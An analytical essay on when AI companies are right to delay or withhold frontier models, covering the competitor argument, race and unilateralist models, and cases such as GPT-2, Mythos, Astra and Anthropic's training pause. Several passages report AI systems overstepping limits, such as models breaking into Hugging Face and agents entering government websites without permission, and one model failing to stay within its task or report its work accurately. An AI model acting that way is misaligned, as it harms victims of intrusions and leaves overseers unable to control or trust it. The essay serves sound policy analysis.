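Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading company would significantly slow its AI development on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI did slow down in August, at least for a while. It couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

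Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepted in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It has said that a further pause in September hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

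Karnofsky could reply that these pauses were short and that OpenAI had a particular reason for them, since one of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Still, the episode is evidence against assuming that a rival will always go ahead. Anyone at Anthropic who argued in July that OpenAI would release its next models regardless would have been wrong about at least one of them.

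In August, OpenAI began rewriting the framework that contains the clause about other developers, and in late September it was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The document it wrote in May to meet its legal duties has a stricter rule. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy it without further protections, and the rule makes no exception for what rivals do. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, the same document compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these dates are fixed, a competitor's careless release can't make a later model look safer.

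### What a company would have to prove

Williams and colleagues write that a company making the competitor argument would have to establish that the competitor's model has passed the relevant danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent protections, and that the company could weaken its own protections without meaningfully increasing the total risk.

Each claim is difficult to establish. Companies often exaggerate what their models can do, and their published tests may not be comparable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor's protections are even harder to assess from outside. Some operate before release or stay secret for security reasons, and two companies can reach the same level of safety by different methods. If a company were 80% sure of each of the three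 claims, and its errors were independent, it would be only about 51% sure that all three were true.

The errors probably aren't independent, because a company that wants to launch has a motive to overrate the rival's model, underrate the rival's protections and underestimate the effect of weakening its own. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation was a sensible response, but OpenAI itself would have judged whether it had met the requirement.

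The third claim also depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, according to the brief, it holds only if attackers know that the rival's model will help them and can easily switch to it. Many won't know, particularly if nobody has published what the model can do, and they may simply try the most famous one. Switching is usually easy between two chatbots, but less so when attackers would have to download the dangerous model and run it on expensive hardware.

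Suppose 100 people try to misuse the company's model and its filter stops them all. If 80 of them then get what they want from the rival, the filter has still stopped the other 20. The executive would be right that most of the work on the filter was wasted, but not that it protected almost nobody. When the harm is as serious as a biological attack, stopping 20% of these people may well be worth six weeks.

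The last condition is that two poorly protected models are no more useful to an attacker than one. The brief calls this unlikely, citing earlier work by Jones and colleagues on how people can combine models. One model may be better at planning and another at writing code. An attacker stuck halfway through an attack with the rival's model might finish it with ours, so our release could do more harm because the rival had already released its model.

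### Accidents add up

The argument is much weaker when the harm comes from a model behaving in ways nobody intended. An attacker needs only one bad model, but an accident can happen with any of them. Suppose each dangerous model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by escaping its developer's control. With n such models, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That gives 1.99% for two models and about 9.6% for ten. The tenth company to release such a model raises the total by about 0.91 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the first. The nine earlier releases reduce the harm it adds by less than 10%, so the companies, like the bandits, can't divide the damage by pointing to what the others did.

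The chances may not be independent. If all ten companies train their models in the same way, the models may share a flaw, and then either several fail or none do. The total would be below 9.6%, and the tenth model might add very little. The total could also be higher, because models that escaped might help one another. A company that cites a shared flaw to justify releasing its model has to concede that the model is dangerous in the same way as everyone else's, which is an awkward basis for releasing it.

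For everyday accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use each model. Williams and colleagues assume that another poorly protected model would expose more people. But if a release mainly draws users away from a worse model, it can reduce the harm. Suppose the rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice in 4 of every 10,000 conversations and ours in 2. A million conversations that move from the rival to us mean 200 fewer pieces of dangerous advice, but a million conversations that wouldn't otherwise have happened mean 200 more. The executive can honestly cite the rival here, but the argument depends on our model being safer, so it doesn't justify weakening the protections.

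The law may not accept the argument either. The brief describes someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that its precautions wouldn't have saved the worker, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the disease. If courts asked only whether the worker would have fallen ill without a particular owner's conduct, they would find none of the owners liable. Courts in some jurisdictions would instead hold each of them liable.

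Meta's threshold has the same weakness as the mine owners' defence. If two companies' models could each make an attack possible, removing just one wouldn't prevent it, so neither model is essential to the attack or critical under Meta's definition. A company might be in a particularly bad position in court if it recognised a danger and protected against it, then weakened its protections because a competitor had none, since it couldn't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

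### A model of the race

Even if every company would prefer a careful industry, each may cut corners because it expects the others to. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this into mathematics in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner matters. Each team has an ability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of

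c − s

wins. The winner's AI then turns out safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A small μ means that teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners decides the race.

How much the teams cut depends on how badly each wants the others not to win. The model calls this enmity, e. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, each of n teams settles on

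s = μ ÷ (n × e),

or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. At this level no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A little less safety would improve its chance of winning, but the victory would be worth correspondingly less.

Information can make things worse. If all the abilities are public, the leader knows how far ahead it is and takes just enough risk to stop the second team from overtaking. At full enmity its safety level equals its lead, and in a close race that is almost nothing. With μ and e both set to 1, the average chance of disaster is:

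| Teams | Nobody knows the abilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely because each has a smaller chance of winning safely. The exception is when teams don't much mind losing, since a bigger field is then likely to have a more skilled winner, who needs to skimp less on safety. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. With two teams that know nothing of each other's ability, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 50% to zero.

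These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no chance to learn from small accidents. But it explains why Anthropic found a delay easiest to promise for cases where it has a clear lead. In the model, a leader with a large lead also slows down for safety, without having promised to, because it can do so and still win.

The teams in the model also choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real companies release models every few months and watch what their rivals do, so restraint can spread. OpenAI's commitment on outside evaluators may be an example, since Altman presented it as matching Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic could now hold back its own strongest models for a while.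 This reverses the executive's argument: if a company's restraint is less useful and puts it at a greater disadvantage when a rival releases, it should be more useful and less of a disadvantage when the rival holds back.

Karnofsky doubts that this kind of exchange could support a general pause. A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each company would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but does best by racing whatever the others do. Companies in that position could gain from an agreement, and several have since proposed joint pacing. But Karnofsky thinks that some companies, which he doesn't name, are not far behind the leaders and would treat any pause by a leader as an opportunity. If he is right, a careful company can still influence some of its rivals, but its restraint gains time only until the others catch up.

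### The Pentagon dispute

In the week Anthropic rewrote its policy, it was also arguing with the US Department of Defense over what the military could do with its Claude models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that the company could lose its contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk" if it didn't accept new terms, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and applied the label. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

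A rival replaced Anthropic very quickly. Someone at the company who had predicted this could say that by refusing, Anthropic lost a major customer and prevented nothing.

That conclusion would be hasty on both counts. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while its critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. The department got a supplier, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it got everything it had asked of Anthropic. They also can't easily tell whether OpenAI could have asked for any limits if Anthropic had quietly agreed. Anthropic's refusal also made the terms a public issue, the sort of side effect Glover thought people forget.

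The harm to Anthropic from refusing was also less clear than it first seemed. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. By late October, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, Anthropic had expanded a different US government deal despite the Pentagon's blacklist. The company couldn't have counted on either development when it refused.

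Within days, Anthropic had accepted the argument about rivals in one case and rejected it in another. The two positions are compatible. A pause in training is meant to lower the total risk from AI, so it loses most of its point if it fails to do that. A refusal to help with surveillance can also be a way for the company to avoid taking part in something it thinks wrong, and it achieves that even if a rival helps instead. Solzhenitsyn would have recognised this attitude, though Glover might have asked whether the refusal left the people under surveillance any better off.

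### When a rival's release changes the facts

A rival's conduct can be evidence about risk. If a competitor has published the weights of an equally capable model, and attackers are already using it, then a company's filter on its own model prevents less misuse than it did. The company might reasonably move some engineers from that filter to a danger the rival hasn't created. It might also have a new reason to release, because the people defending hospitals and power grids now face attackers with better tools. That would support giving the model to those defenders first. Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause covered a similar case, in which AI itself would help with the defence.

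The executive has much less evidence. The rival hasn't released anything yet, and OpenAI's year shows that companies sometimes cancel a launch. Nobody has tested the rival's filter. If the company launches now and the rival follows in a month, attackers will use the company's model for that month, and the rival's executives can cite the launch as their own reason not to wait.

The company can learn more by waiting for the rival to launch, then running the same 1,000 test attacks on the rival's model. If 200 get through, and the model is as capable as the company's own, the company has learned something about how much its own filter can achieve. It would still have to consider accidents, attackers who wouldn't switch, and how much of the public benefit the rival now provides. If only 8 get through, the rival has met a stricter standard than the company's, and an executive who took the comparison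 seriously would have to argue for a longer delay.

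## Safety as a reason to withhold, and mixed motives

A company that delays a release for safety may also want publicity, be short of chips, or be about to sell shares. Outsiders now know enough about several delays to compare what each company said, what evidence it offered, what it gave up, and what happened next.

### GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It could show samples of convincing text but no cases of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it had no product to sell. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One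 Thing*, is still unsure whether the delay was a marketing gimmick but leans towards thinking the worry was genuine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, says GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but the concern was reasonable at the time.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. This reason depended on an untestable prediction about how rivals would react. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began. ChatGPT was already famous when Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. The delay now looks like a large commercial loss, but nobody at Anthropic knew how large it would be when they chose to wait, so it is weaker evidence of what the company will knowingly give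 up.

The evidence for holding back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was much stronger. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, which it had never done before for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026). Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word about the danger, partly because a bluff involving so many large firms would soon have backfired.

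Anthropic earned some revenue from the restricted model, which it priced at $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. But it also promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations, and gave up sales to everyone without access. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially.

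In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The people repairing software therefore had a useful head start, but it lasted only months.

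### OpenAI's two delays

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because of the "critical" cybersecurity threshold mentioned earlier. Altman also said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI may also have wanted to keep staff. Four people who had led work on safety, ethics or the company's mission had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much that quarter. Mowshowitz mentions how impressive Astra was when he explains why Anthropic did badly against OpenAI in the same period.

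In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and making it persist when the task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by withholding it. Jain's explanation is unusually specific, although she gave no numerical threshold in the remarks CBS quotes.

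The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI may not have chosen this convenient-looking date, since Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents entered government websites without permission. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

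### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for them. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer delay of this kind. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

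Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. He said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure. His group, the AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models of AI progress, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so a run that starts in January can use what its staff have learned since November. The 14-day wait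 would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

If the estimate is right, the training delay gives the world little extra time. That is less of a problem for Anthropic's stated purpose of making its next model better aligned and harder to steal. Scripps News reports that the company is using the time to set up computing systems that better protect the model's weights, and engineers can get a lot of that done in six weeks. But if Anthropic loses only a few days of progress, it also gives up less than Amodei suggested. It may give up more by moving staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had moved indefinitely to safety and security work before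 the larger transfer mentioned earlier, which includes several senior leaders.

The sharpest criticism of the delay, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone inside would expose it. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

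### The jump in the share price

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks. They rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A reader could easily conclude that investors rewarded Anthropic for being careful, or that the company announced the delay to raise its share price.

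But too much else happened that day. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. They had already risen roughly 11% the Friday before, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, thinks the safety measures helped, but also mentions investors looking for a bargain after the price had fallen below Anthropic's $83 offering price. Alphabet, which had announced no pause, rose 7.4%. Cybersecurity stocks rose even more after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

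The share price was also volatile, ranging from about $74 to $123 in little more than a week, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The prospectus had disclosed the training delay five weeks earlier, so only the other measures were news to anyone who had read it.

The rise does show that investors didn't see the whole package as a serious loss, but not why. They may have thought that safety was good for business or that the delay was trivial, and an index fund could have bought the shares without considering either. The rise also isn't evidence of Amodei's motives, since he couldn't have known which way the price would go.

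### Other reasons a company might have

After the Mythos announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to say "most powerful". A warning about a model's hacking skills also advertises its coding skills. But Anthropic backed this warning with flaws that software companies could check, so the model could be dangerous even if the warning also served as marketing.

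**Selling shares.** Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings about AI beside their launches and fundraising, and finds that every warning this year came close to one or the other. But if a company has a launch or financing event every three weeks, any warning it publishes will fall within 11 days of one, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test would be whether warnings cluster around these events more than the company's other announcements do. Companies can also cite safety when they postpone a share sale. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that OpenAI put off its listing partly because its losses were growing, though the company preferred to talk about safety.

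Big Technology also wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. Capacity does seem to have been tight. When Fable 5 came out in June, Mowshowitz warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that subscribers might lose access to it within weeks if demand was too high. But a company short of chips can raise prices or ration use without claiming that its model is dangerous. Anthropic later did charge more, which suggests it could have done so in April if chips had been the only problem.

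The American Conservative argues that "pacing" AI would let the leading companies cut their spending without fearing that hungrier competitors would overtake them. It compares this to an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some people support a ban on moral grounds and others because they profit from it. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, welcomes a pause but worries that the companies want to prevent government regulation. She also asks whether an agreement between them to slow down would break antitrust law.

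The companies have replied to some of this. Amodei said that rivals use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that caution is just good advertising. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei insisting that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI law. A company seeking legal protection would be unlikely to ask for that. But the draft bill that Anthropic had privately circulated a few weeks earlier was much friendlier to AI companies, so the essay alone doesn't establish what the company wants.

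### Kant's shopkeeper

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does it because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit, because he isn't acting from duty, but he still does what duty requires and doesn't cheat the child.

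Withholding a dangerous model is still the right decision when a company does it for selfish reasons. If the company is only protecting its reputation, the people the model might have harmed are just as safe as if it had acted out of concern for them. It would be odd for them to want the model released because the company's motives were impure.

Most companies that delay releasing a model are probably motivated by both concern for safety and a wish for good publicity. Suppose a company's reasons to release have a strength of 10, and it waits if its motives for waiting add up to more than that. If concern for safety has a strength of 12 and the wish for good publicity 4, the company would wait even if nobody knew. If those strengths are reversed, it would wait even if the model were harmless. If both are 7, neither motive would be enough alone. All three companies would make the same announcement,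 but only the first would wait in secret.

American courts ask a similar question. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had told a radio station about a dress code for teachers. The Supreme Court held that the board should get a chance to show it would have made the same decision without that reason. For an AI company, the question is whether it would still have waited without the publicity, the chip shortage or the share sale. Outsiders can rarely test this directly, but they can compare the decision with others the company made when it had less to gain.

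A bad motive can also affect how a company withholds a model. A company that wants publicity will choose delays that people notice, and may neglect dull work like securing the model's weights. One that mainly wants to hurt rivals will leave the restrictions that affect them in place the longest. Unlike Kant's shopkeeper, who has only one honest price to charge, an AI company has to decide how long to wait, whom to exempt and which risks to work on, and those choices may reveal its real aims.

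### Four tests of pretext

A pretext is a justification that someone offers to hide the real motive. No test can prove what people were thinking, but four questions make a pretext harder to maintain. Did the company set the standard before it knew the result? Did it give up something it valued by waiting? Can it say what evidence would change its decision? Does it treat similar cases alike?

If the company with the leaky misuse filter waits, it does well on three of these, though the real cases are less clear. It set its limit before it ran the test, the delay annoys its biggest customers, and a passing result would end the delay.

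| Delay | Was there a standard beforehand? | What did the company knowingly give up? | What would end the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | Very little | No sign of misuse of the smaller versions |
| First Claude | No public one | Hard to say, before ChatGPT | A smaller gap with the best public models |
| Mythos | Anthropic set one when it announced the delay | Wider sales and part of its lead | Strong enough safeguards |
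| Astra | Yes, in a published framework that OpenAI then began to rewrite | Some weeks of training | Ruling out the "critical" threshold, or better protections |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A "bar" with no published number | A finished, more persistent model | A model that stays within its task |
| Anthropic's training delay | No, Anthropic raised its standard when it decided to wait | Disputed, from days to weeks of progress | Anthropic's own satisfaction |

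Setting a standard beforehand stops a company from choosing a reason to suit the result. But the company may discover a danger that no existing threshold covers, and releasing the model just to avoid looking arbitrary would be foolish. After withholding the model, it should publish the new standard and apply it to its next model.

Outsiders can easily misjudge how much delaying a release costs a company. A company might lose billions in sales but avoid an even larger loss from lawsuits, and a small company's delay may cost little in dollars but a large share of its income. Only losses caused by the delay count. If Anthropic would have been short of chips for Mythos anyway, it could not have made some of the sales it "gave up" in spring 2026.

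The clearest case of evidence ending a delay came earlier, in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for launch, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The quick release counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company using safety to hide some other problem would have needed a new excuse once the tests had eased the safety concern.

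Courts also rely heavily on comparing similar cases. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a company said it had refused to rehire a Black mechanic because he had joined an illegal protest against it. The Supreme Court thought it would be especially relevant if the company had kept white employees who had done comparably serious things.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced that its filters weren't good enough for new frontier models. He could reasonably answer that more capable models need better filters. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published its filters' results for both Fable 5.2 and the models it withheld.

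Fable's safeguards stop other companies from using the model for advanced work on building frontier AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons for this, including an ordinary wish not to help competitors. But if the reason is that AI should not speed up the development of more powerful AI, it applies equally to Anthropic's own researchers. The 14-day wait imposes a small part of the restriction on them.

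### What withholding costs other people

Delaying a model out of sincere concern for safety can still be a mistake, because people go without its benefits in the meantime. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, list new cures and cheap robotic labour among the benefits that a slower AI industry might postpone. They still think governments should prepare to slow the automation of AI research, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. A company could apply the same idea to a single model by starting with restrictions that are easy to reverse and don't affect most users.

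Whether a restriction is reasonable depends partly on what the company would have done without it. Fable's safeguards are triggered by some harmless questions and, by Mowshowitz's estimate, send about 5% of a typical user's requests to the weaker Opus model, which is especially annoying for biologists. But Anthropic wasn't going to offer the public an unrestricted Mythos, so without those safeguards users would have got the weaker model for every request.

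**Defenders may go without tools.** After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the attackers had done. The American Conservative reports that the company couldn't use Claude Opus or Fable, because their safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity, so it turned to the open Chinese model GLM. The safeguards hindered the victim and did nothing to stop the attack, which came from another developer's models. Trusted access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, is a sensible remedy, but it helps only those the developer thought to include. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as JPMorganChase but have no one who could apply for access.

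Withholding a model from the public can leave power with the insiders who have access to it. Big Technology asks who gains when only a few already dominant companies have the best models. Some of the Glasswing partners compete with firms that were left out. Anthropic also held information about flaws in most of the world's important software. Mowshowitz points out that it could, in theory, have used those flaws to attack people, and credits it for refusing that power. Still, it is uncomfortable for everyone else's security to depend on one company's restraint. Restricting access also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can't get in. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

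These drawbacks suggest that a company withholding a model owes other people more than simply holding it back, though they don't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos in April. The company can share what it learns, fix the flaws it has found, extend access to defenders who aren't its usual customers, and limit its own use of the model. If it does none of this, withholding the model from the public gives it an advantage over everyone else, whether or not it intended that.

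### The unilateralist's curse

In the race described earlier, companies cut corners because they want to win. But someone may release a dangerous model even if every company cares only about the public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it would be too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees. He mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

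This can happen whenever several people can each act alone and one person's action affects everyone. If each acts on their own honest estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and that person's estimate is likely to be too high.

Suppose five developers each have a similar model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

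1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. With ten developers it is about 65%. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%. A developer that is careful enough for a world in which it is the only one may therefore be far too careless in a group of five.

The real figure could be lower because developers often use similar tests and the same outside evaluators, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always erred together, the chance would be 10%. Some wrong releases also do no harm. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two recent master's graduates in computer science published a copy they had made themselves, and no serious harm followed.

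Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should lean towards doing what the group would do. They could share their evidence, treat the others' caution as a sign that their own judgment may be wrong, or agree to follow a vote. If the five developers released a model only when at least three of them judged it safe, they would release the dangerous one less than 1% of the time.

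Letting the most cautious developer decide creates the opposite problem, because safe models are blocked too often. If each of the five developers has a veto and a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they will block it 41% of the time. The argument therefore supports giving other developers' restraint some weight, but not requiring everyone to stop whenever one of them does.

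How much weight a developer should give a rival's decision to withhold a model depends on the rival's reasons. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone tests it, and each developer's tests give the right answer 90% of the time. A developer whose tests say "safe" can be 90% confident. If it then learns that an equally competent rival tested a similar model and judged it dangerous, its confidence should fall to 50%. Developers therefore have a good reason to compare results before launching.

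If the company knows only that its rival has held back a model, and that there is a 50% chance the rival would have done so anyway for business reasons, the company's confidence should fall only to about 84%. The drop should be even smaller if the problem was specific to the rival's model, as GPT-6.1's trouble with staying on task may have been. Pretexts can therefore do harm even when the company using them was right to wait. If companies often say "safety" when they mean a chip shortage or a share sale, their competitors will learn to ignore the word even when the danger is real.

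## How safety objections lose influence inside companies

Suppose a tester at the company with the leaky filter reads the 13 attacks that succeeded. Twelve produced nothing worse than insults, but one produced working instructions for shutting down a hospital's computers. The tester thinks the company should delay the launch until engineers have fixed whatever let that attack through. But that decision belongs to an executive who has never read a test log, and the objection reaches the executive through several other people, each of whom shortens it.

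| Document | What its author writes about the filter |
|---|---|
| Tester's notes | 13 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, and one gave working instructions for shutting down a hospital's computers |
| Testing team's report | 13 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, one of them serious |
| Safety committee's summary | 1.3% failure rate against a 1% limit, fix expected in six weeks |
| Slide for the launch meeting | Misuse filter: amber |

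A safety objection can lose influence without anyone lying. An executive with forty items to review needs summaries, but if an objection is summarized only as "amber", the executive can't know that a hospital is involved.

The objection may also never reach the executive. If it has to go through five people who each pass it on 80% of the time, it arrives only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A second, independent route of the same length would raise that to about 55%. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff who suspect a breach of its safety policy. This could work better still if it leads straight to someone with authority, but many good objections concern dangers that the policy doesn't mention.

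### Why people keep quiet

The tester may decide not to object. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about possible problems, and it treats this silence as a collective phenomenon. A new tester can learn from colleagues that speaking up is unwise without seeing a manager punish anyone for it.

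NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* reports that 85% of the working MBA students interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. It also cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Fear is only part of the explanation. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* describes a study of 40 employees, most of whom had kept concerns from their supervisors. Their third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

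These figures cover concerns ranging from clumsy workflows to serious ethical worries, and none of them come from AI companies. AI researchers may find it easier to speak up, since a rival would probably hire them if they lost their jobs. But they have complained of pressure to stay silent. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees called on AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public about dangers, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal.

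When staff don't voice their objections to a tight schedule, executives may also reasonably but wrongly conclude that the staff can manage it, and make the next one tighter.

### How the ethical question drops out

If the tester does speak up, colleagues may turn the objection into a question about something else. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes how people deceive themselves into acting in their own interest while believing that they have kept to their moral principles. They stop seeing the ethical side of the decision and see an ordinary business problem. In the table, this happens when a percentage replaces the hospital.

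They identify four things that make this self-deception easier. One is euphemism. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, from the University of Texas, cites people who say they "greased the wheels" when they paid a bribe. Another is the slippery slope, where 13 failures look normal if the last two models shipped with 11 and 12. People also misjudge what caused a harm, so a team may put all the blame on the attacker and none on the filter. Finally, people see events from their own point of view, so someone who thinks of themselves as careful may not notice when they are being careless.

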